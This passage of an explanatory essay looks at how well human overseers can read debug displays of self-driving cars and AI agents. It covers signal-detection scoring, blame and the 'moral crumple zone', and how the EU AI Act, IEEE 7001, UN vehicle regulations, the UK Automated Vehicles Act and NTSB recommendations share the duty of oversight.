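A test that includes failures needs a score that separates the ability to notice faults from general suspicion. Signal detection theory uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of faults at which the reader intervenes, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal scenes at which the reader intervenes. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and subtracts the false alarm position from the hit position. A hit rate of 80 percent is at +0.84 and a false alarm rate of 10 percent is at −1.28, so d′ is 2.12. A reader who intervenes equally often whether or not there is a fault scores zero.

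In this invented example, readers each watch 1,000 scenes, of which 10 contain a fault.

| Reader | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0 | 0 | Cannot be calculated | 99.0% |
| Road view only | 5 | 99 | 1.28 | 89.6% |
| With display A | 8 | 297 | 1.37 | 70.1% |
| With display B | 8 | 99 | 2.12 | 89.9% |

The reader who never intervenes makes the most correct decisions but catches no faults, and so is useless as an overseer. Displays A and B produce the same number of hits, but A mainly made its reader more willing to intervene, and d′ hardly changed. B helped its reader tell faults from normal driving. Even with B, 99 of the reader's 107 interventions are unnecessary because faults are so rare. After a few weeks of this, an operator may well start to hesitate before intervening.

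The same calculation works for the approval screens that Hossain and colleagues tested, if refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit and refusing a legitimate one as a false alarm. The short description gives a d′ of about 1.3, and the screen organised around consequences gives about 1.8. People using the second screen also refused more legitimate requests, but greater caution explains only part of why they refused more unsafe ones.

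Ten faults are too few to measure one reader's hit rate, because eight hits out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. Testers therefore need more faults than real driving contains, but frequent faults keep people more alert than real driving does. Testers can run one session with many faults to measure how well people tell them from normal scenes, and a long session with very few to find out whether people still notice them.

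### How many readers to test

The number of readers needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. For two equal groups, the usual 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number per group is roughly 15.7 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.86, as in the online R5 study, requires about 22 readers per group. A driving display is harder to read than R5's six labelled boxes, so a safer assumption is an effect of 0.5, which requires about 63 per group. If testers expect a quarter of the readers to miss the delayed retest, they should start with 84 per group.

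The formula also helps in judging findings of "no difference". If Qu and colleagues divided their 30 participants equally, they could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger. Their glasses may have improved people's predictions by a useful amount that was too small for the study to detect. In the 2022 driving study, Colley and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 224 people, and had 216 left after excluding those who failed attention checks. About 108 people saw each layer and 108 did not, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. They found no change in self-rated understandability, which is fairly good evidence that none of the layers had a large effect on it.

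### Displays, training and experts

A better display is the easiest remedy for unfamiliar symbols because it helps everyone who looks at it. The word "planned" beside a line would help both jurors and operators without training. But designers must decide in advance which facts matter, so the display will leave out facts that readers need in situations the designers did not foresee. It also cannot show data that the company has withheld or reasons that the engineers don't know.

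Training can cover some of those unforeseen situations. An operator who has watched a label change repeatedly before several simulated crashes may recognise the danger in a street no designer had considered. Training is also the only remedy for slow reactions, since a display that takes ten seconds to interpret doesn't help someone who has two. The evidence for training is limited, though. Vinter's experiments suggest that a short course on symbols would not be enough. Practice at finding faults seems more promising, but Siu and colleagues only suggested it.

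Experts can help when there is time to consult them, which an operator traveling at 45 mph doesn't have. In Benavides, the hacker recovered data that no redesign of the display would have produced. Cummings could also admit what she couldn't explain, which a tidy replay would have left out. But a juror who relies on an expert has to judge the expert, often with another expert on the opposing side.

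A company could compare all three with the test described above. One group would read the original debug display and another a redesigned one. A third would read the original after a course in spotting faults, and a fourth would watch the original with an expert's commentary. At 63 readers per group, the company would need 252 people, or 336 to allow for those who miss the retest.

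## Responsibility and legal duties when the overseer cannot read the display

A company can skip a test like that and still name somebody as the overseer of its system. If the system then hurts someone, people will naturally ask why the overseer didn't stop it. Whether the overseer deserves the blame depends on what they could have known and what they could have done, two conditions that philosophers have attached to responsibility since Aristotle. Applied to displays, the argument runs:

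1. An overseer is fairly answerable for failing to prevent a harm only if they could have known it was coming and could have acted in time.
2. An overseer who cannot interpret a display cannot learn from it that the system is going wrong.
3. If nothing else would have warned them in time, they could not have known.
4. They are therefore not fairly answerable for that failure.
5. A company that appoints such a person has gained somebody to blame, but no protection against the failure.

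Step 3 is easy to overlook. An operator who cannot read the screen but can see through the windscreen has another source of warning, so by this argument they are excused only for dangers they could not have seen through it.

An operator who cannot read the display may be at fault, for example for skipping the training. More often the company is responsible for the operator's ignorance, because it chose the display, hired the operator and never checked whether the operator could read it. The operator's failure to speak up is a weak defence for the company, because people are poor judges of their own understanding, as the R5 studies found, and someone who misreads a display may not know there is anything to report.

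### The duty to watch the road

Companies can reply that drivers and test operators agree to watch the road whatever the screen shows. This argument is strong for the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, where a phone had distracted the person at the wheel and the danger was outside the car.

According to Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), people deciding whether to blame someone for an unintended harm ordinarily consider whether the person should have prevented it and whether the person could have. Accepting a duty to watch the road therefore doesn't settle every case, because it establishes what the operator should have done but not what they could have done.

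Suppose a test car travelling at 45 mph suddenly steers towards a barrier 10 metres away. It will hit the barrier in half a second, too soon for even an attentive operator to react. If the screen had shown the planned path two seconds earlier, an operator who was looking at it and could read it might have had time to react. But a company that tells its operators never to take their eyes off the road can't fairly blame one of them for missing a warning that appeared only on a display.

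The reply has least force for remote assistants, such as the one in Austin, who have no windscreen to look through.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the accident. The operator protects the reputation of the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

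One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. The control room had a misleading valve light and no direct indicator of the cooling water level in one of the tanks. The automatic system had this measurement, but the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

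Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who relied on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was making things worse.

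French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback and the pilots' training among the causes, but Elish found that American news reports focused on the pilots. She argues that certification encourages this because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Uber's data showed "no faults" in Tempe for a similar reason.

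Elish also discusses the Tempe crash, but it is a weaker example because the NTSB later established that the operator was looking at her phone, not the car's tablet. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while Uber faced no criminal charges. One can think both that the operator deserved a penalty and that Uber escaped too lightly. The term "moral crumple zone" tends to merge these judgements because it implies that any blame the operator receives belongs to somebody else.

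People don't always blame the nearest human. In an experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, participants usually blamed the robot when they learned that it was autonomous and that the human was only monitoring it, according to North Carolina State University. The Benavides jury also held Tesla partly responsible.

Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it hadn't, so technicians repeated the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the facts came out slowly, after investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could learn of the overdoses only from patients who reported pain. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators knew that something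 was wrong but lacked the information to fix it. An overseer with a partly readable display may therefore be especially exposed to blame, because outsiders can see that the overseer had some warning but may not notice how little information it gave.

Elish limits her claims to public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and does not analyse legal liability. Her concept helps us recognise a pattern in how people talk about accidents. To decide how much blame a particular operator deserves, we still have to ask what that person could have known and done.

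### Whether a clearer display shifts blame

Researchers often cite an experiment by Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, on how people assign blame when a robot explains itself, but they disagree about its result. Wortham and colleagues cite it for the claim that people blame a transparent robot less and humans more. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, says that people blamed the robot more and others less.

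Kim and Hinds's abstract matches neither description. They varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people blamed it more, and blamed themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot less. The explanation reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

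This result does not suggest that a company can move blame from its product to its staff by adding a display. It is mildly encouraging for the staff, because people who understand why a robot acted may be less inclined to suspect a colleague. But the experiment involved explanations and fellow participants rather than debug displays and professional overseers, and a jury could react differently.

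Some evidence also suggests that a display could make things worse for an overseer. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments in which people judged those with relevant knowledge to be more of a cause of an outcome than ignorant people who had acted identically, seemingly because participants found it easier to imagine how a knowledgeable person could have prevented the outcome.

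The two findings are compatible because Kim and Hinds's experiment gave the explanation to the people assigning blame, whereas in the other experiments the person being judged had the knowledge. A safety operator with a debug display would look knowledgeable, even if they could not read it. Jurors who watch a replay with a box marked "pedestrian" can easily imagine the operator seeing that box and braking. The defence would have to show them the operator's screen as it appeared at the time, at full speed and without an expert's commentary.

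Companies may also have a reason to leave their systems opaque, because an explanation that exposes a fault can bring blame on the company that supplied it. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants judged an AI system in a medical scenario. They blamed the developer modestly more when the system discriminated than when it was opaque, or when it could explain itself and did not discriminate. Voluntary transparency therefore probably won't be enough, at least for the faults that matter most.

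### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on those who make or use "high-risk" systems. It divides these duties between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. An agent that sorts job applications would normally be high-risk, but the agent that wrote to the charity's donors probably would not.

| Article | What it requires | What this means for a display | What it leaves open |
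|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | There is a record from which to build a replay | Which parts of the internal state to save, how often and in what format |
| 13, information for deployers | Deployers can interpret the output, and receive clear instructions that cover the system's limits | Readers get a key to the symbols and a list of known weaknesses | Whether the person on shift understands what their employer received |
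| 14, human oversight | The interface lets overseers notice anomalies, interpret output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop the system | The display must help people recognise a wrong state | How many failures an overseer must catch, and how quickly |
| 26, duties of deployers | Overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Staff learn to use this display and have the power to act on it | What counts as competence, and how to test it |

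Suppose the recruitment agent repeats the mistake in the donor trace and rejects qualified applicants because it searches for "yes" in a column that uses "Y". A good log under Article 12 would contain both the column and the search. The instructions under Article 13 might warn that the agent sometimes misreads codes. Article 14 would require the provider to give the reviewer an interface suited to noticing such errors, and Article 26 would require the employer to choose a trained reviewer with the authority to reverse a rejection.

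Even with all this in place, the reviewer could still miss the error. A reviewer who has to check 200 rejections an hour has 18 seconds for each. Article 26 requires "support", which could reasonably include enough time, but it doesn't specify how much. Article 14 requires that the overseer be enabled to interpret the output correctly, "as appropriate and proportionate", but it sets no minimum success rate. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study caught about half of the wrong answers, and a provider can't tell from Article 14 whether that would be acceptable.

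The Act also does little to ensure that explanations are faithful. A reviewer can correctly interpret the output "reject" without knowing what led to it. Article 13 covers information that helps to explain the output, but only where applicable, and none of the four articles plainly requires the on-screen explanation to show what determined the decision.

Self-driving cars mostly fall outside these duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in products listed in Section B of Annex I, which includes motor vehicles. The EU must take the Act's design requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. But the requirement for competent, trained overseers is a duty on deployers, not a design requirement, so the new rules need not include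 it. The Act therefore gives little direct help to a safety operator in a European test car.

### New dates and a weaker training duty

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The amending law that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The dates were moved because delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

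The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI had a sufficient level of literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. The preamble's reason is that the strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms especially. In practice, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), this means documenting training programmes but not certifying that each individual is competent. Deployers of high-risk systems still have the more specific duties.

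The strict version would have been difficult to enforce, since even people with machine-learning experience misread the charts in Kaur and colleagues' survey. But course attendance records are poor evidence that anyone can read a display. An employer that wants to show "necessary competence" under Article 26 would do better to keep the results of a test in which staff had to identify faults from the display.

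Official guidance does not yet fill these gaps. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explain which systems are high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that guidance on the compliance duties would follow. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

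Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so a company cannot avoid its duties by putting a person in front of a screen.

The definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk, may leave more room for argument. Under the Omnibus, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The preamble excludes tools intended only for user assistance or convenience. A provider might describe software that summarises alarms for an operator as a convenience, but the software could still be a safety component because the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people.

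### A standard with levels for different readers

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering body IEEE, is more specific about how transparent a system should be to different groups. It has separate scales, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. A company can set a target for each group before it builds a system, and an assessor can use the same scales to grade an existing one.

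The table applies the scale for users to a safety operator in a test car. The requirements are paraphrases, and the examples are invented.

| Level | What users must get | Example in the test car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written information about how the system behaves, with example situations | A manual that explains the green band and the yield fence |
| 2 | Interactive material for practising with the system | A simulator in which a pedestrian's label keeps changing |
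| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | "Braked because the cyclist's predicted path crossed the car's path" |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system would do in a given situation | "The car would stop if the cyclist turned left" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | "Not yielding" appears beside the cyclist without a request |

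A safety operator has no time to ask questions in an emergency, so levels 3 and 4 would help mainly in training or after an odd manoeuvre. The simulator and the automatic warning would be more useful on the road. Dreamview updates continuously, but it displays data without explaining it, so an assessor probably would not place it at level 5.

An assessor can check the standard's levels by seeing whether a car has a simulator or answers a question, but the levels don't measure whether operators understand the answer. A level 3 explanation can also be brief and immediate without being a good account of what happened inside a learned planner. A company could use the standard to decide what each group should receive, then run a reading test to find out whether the group understands it.

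### Rules that ask the driver to understand less

Some vehicle rules avoid the problem by reducing what the person has to interpret. UN Regulation No. 157 lets the driver of a Level 3 car stop watching the road while the system drives. The driver needs to know when to take over, but not what the car has detected. The car must show clearly whether the system is on, and must signal a failure, an emergency manoeuvre or a demand to take over. After a demand, it must normally give the driver at least 10 seconds before it starts slowing to a stop.

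UN Regulation No. 171, which came into force in 2024, covers driver assistance. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention and warn them if not, and the manufacturer must inform drivers about the system's limits. Most of the burden stays with the driver, who has to notice when the car is about to make a mistake. The United States does not apply either regulation. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, which relies heavily on the manufacturer's own documented case that its system is safe.

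The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest towards accepting the responsibility argument. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally not criminally liable for how it drives. Each authorised car has a company that is responsible to the regulator for its behaviour. If the car demands a takeover, the user-in-charge becomes responsible again once the time allowed runs out. The user-in-charge must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to respond. A licensed operator must oversee the vehicle on journeys without a user-in-charge.

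This protection covers only authorised cars. A driver using an assistance system remains responsible, as does a safety operator in a test car that is not yet authorised, so the people with the hardest monitoring jobs benefit least. The government has planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, and much will depend on detailed regulations, including those on remote oversight.

### The NTSB's recommendations after Tempe

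In December 2019, three weeks after adopting its Tempe report, the NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated cars on public roads and check whether each company had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of the operator's attention. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing agencies, to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

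The requests to NHTSA, Arizona and the association were about attention and risk planning, which was a reasonable priority after Tempe. None of them covered what an operator should be able to see of the software's internal state, or how well an operator should understand it. A company could have met every request with an attentive operator who did not know that a changing label was dangerous.

The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, and they have had limited results. NHTSA kept its safety self-assessments voluntary. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated systems, which helps investigators, but the order does not require a review of a company's plans before testing starts. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary national programme for reviewing automated vehicles. Arizona's 2021 law on automated vehicles relies on written statements from companies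 operating driverless cars, without the expert review that the NTSB wanted. The association issued new guidelines in 2020 but cannot impose them on states. Uber completed the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora in January 2021.

### Who has to understand the system

| Rule | Who carries most of the burden | What the overseer must understand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The maker for the interface and instructions, the deployer for choosing and training people | The output and the system's limits, well enough to notice when something is wrong |
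| IEEE 7001 | The maker, up to the level it chooses for each group | Whatever the chosen level leaves unexplained |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The maker | A demand to take over |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | The driver, whose attention the car must monitor | The road, and the limits of the assistance |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The company behind the authorised car | A demand to take over |
| NTSB recommendations | The company testing the car, with review by a regulator | Not specified |

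The UN rule for Level 3 and the UK Act probably place the fairest burden on the person in the car, because a demand to take over is much easier to understand than a debug display. They can rely on such a demand only because the car must be able to operate safely without help for several seconds. There is no such guarantee for a test car or for an AI agent that is about to send 212 letters, so an overseer who can read the evidence has to judge whether the system's next step is right.

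These rules cover investigators less thoroughly than overseers. Article 12 of the AI Act should ensure that a log exists, but it doesn't prescribe a common format, and the instructions for interpreting the log go to the deployer. A family suing a manufacturer may still need its own expert to decode the data. IEEE 7001 has scales for investigators and legal experts, but companies can ignore it. The UK Act creates inspectors who investigate incidents to improve safety, without deciding who was to blame.

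The new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, may also help people who sue. It lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence and present it in an easily understandable way. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise, a presumption the plaintiffs in Benavides did not have.
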